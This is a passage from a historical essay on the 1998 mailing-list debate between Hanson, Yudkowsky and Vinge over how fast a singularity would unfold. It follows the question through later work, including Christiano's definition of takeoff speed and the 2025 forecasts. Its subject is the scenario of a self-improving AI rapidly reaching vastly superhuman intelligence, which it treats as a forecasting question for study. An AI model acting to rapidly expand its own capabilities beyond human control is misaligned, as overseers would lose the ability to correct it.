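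Vinge had already told Bostrom that speed was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. On 16 September he restated his two points to the list without adding an analysis of speed. In "O.K. Uncle", sent the same day, Hanson admitted that he had been mistaken to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to sustain a focused discussion, but he conceded nothing about whether the change would be fast. He complained that Vinge also had dramatic opinions about timing, which Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend".

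Yudkowsky thought the debate should be about an event in the world, regardless of what Vinge had meant. He told Hanson that his own version was an instance of Vinge's concept, with superhuman intelligence, unknowability and changed rules, plus positive feedback. If his version was sound, he argued, the concept was too. This reasoning can show that a singularity is possible but not how fast it would be, because a different instance might be just as coherent and take a century.

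On 17 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky for his best argument for explosive economic growth, and for a list of the growth processes he would accept as comparisons. Hanson's suggestions included evolution, cities, scientific progress and computer programs that learn. Yudkowsky replied that he accepted none of them, because he had written a design for a self-improving AI and did not need analogies. He considered even those that favoured a singularity worthless. He expected a mind about five times as powerful as a human to move very quickly to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence, for reasons that he said only people with technical knowledge could assess. He admitted that he could use his theory to disprove other people's claims but not yet to prove his own.

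Hanson replied the next day that there was no need to consider arguments against the claim until someone clarified it and offered at least one argument for it. He asked what "X times human power" meant, since machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn, and the timing of change by economic growth. He said anyone who rejected these measures had to suggest others. He also wanted exact definitions of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining".

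The exchange then deteriorated. Yudkowsky had just called the doubling calculation an illustration, and Hanson said it was by far the most technical argument on timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages. When Hanson dismissed another post as "suggestive prose", Yudkowsky said it came from the summary of a much longer design that was too big for the mailing list. Peter McCluskey wrote to Hanson on 21 September that probably no more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria for experts who agreed with him. McCluskey also suspected that Yudkowsky had not understood what Hanson wanted.

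The two points in Vinge's definition do not mention speed, so he did not have to discuss it to defend them. But he had published a forecast of "a month or two" in 1993, and in 1998 he still told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast". He needed to support that forecast, though a rough argument would have been enough because he presented it as a conjecture. His comparison with natural selection was a start, but he never estimated how much faster the next stage would be.

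Yudkowsky gave the shortest times with the greatest confidence, so his estimates needed the most justification. They rested on a design that nobody had built. When asked where they came from, he told Hanson, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". That may have given him reason to believe the estimates, but other people needed to see how the design produced them.

Hanson was right to ask for a measure of speed, but his rule about the burden of proof suits a referee, who can simply reject an unsupported claim, better than someone who has to plan. A government deciding how to prepare needs some estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff, even if every argument for one is poor. Hanson's format also led him to leave unanswered one of the few arguments with an explicit timetable, though he was the participant best placed to examine it. He told the list, in a remark Yudkowsky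 quoted back to him, that he had not answered Bostrom's upload argument because Vinge had disavowed it. Five days later, Vinge wrote that he did not think he had written off that scenario.

### The argument after 1998

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could quickly improve its own capabilities. By then they disagreed less about speed in general, since Hanson had published his essay on an economy that might double within weeks. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many organisations to share improvements and so speed up together. They were still arguing about who owed an analysis in their closing posts, which included Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why".

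Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which comes much closer to what Hanson had requested fifteen years earlier. In it he asks how much intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself, and he acknowledges that people had made very little attempt to formalize Good's argument.

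In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published an article on the subject in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level, and that this would lead to superintelligence, each "soon after" the one before, by which he meant within decades. That puts him within More's range for the first interval. The journal published more than twenty responses in 2012. Hanson, Broderick and Bostrom contributed, as did Frank Tipler and Francis Heylighen, both of whom Hanson had invited in 1998 without success.

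Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises Chalmers's view of the first interval, so Thorstad could be right even if merely human-level machines transformed the economy quickly.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff speed that uses Hanson's measure. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than five times the rate in 1995. Many people who now expect a "slow" takeoff therefore expect faster change than most gradualists did in 1998.

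Forecasters still disagree about both intervals. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI advances from programming better than any person to superintelligence in about a year, and robots transform industry within a few years after that. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, largely because, as More had argued, organisations adapt slowly.

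Research from 2026 has not narrowed either range much. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for AI research was too uncertain to rule out a rapid acceleration. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected only small productivity gains, but they were predicting the effect of tools they expected to use. Even if they are right, a superintelligence might change the economy much faster.
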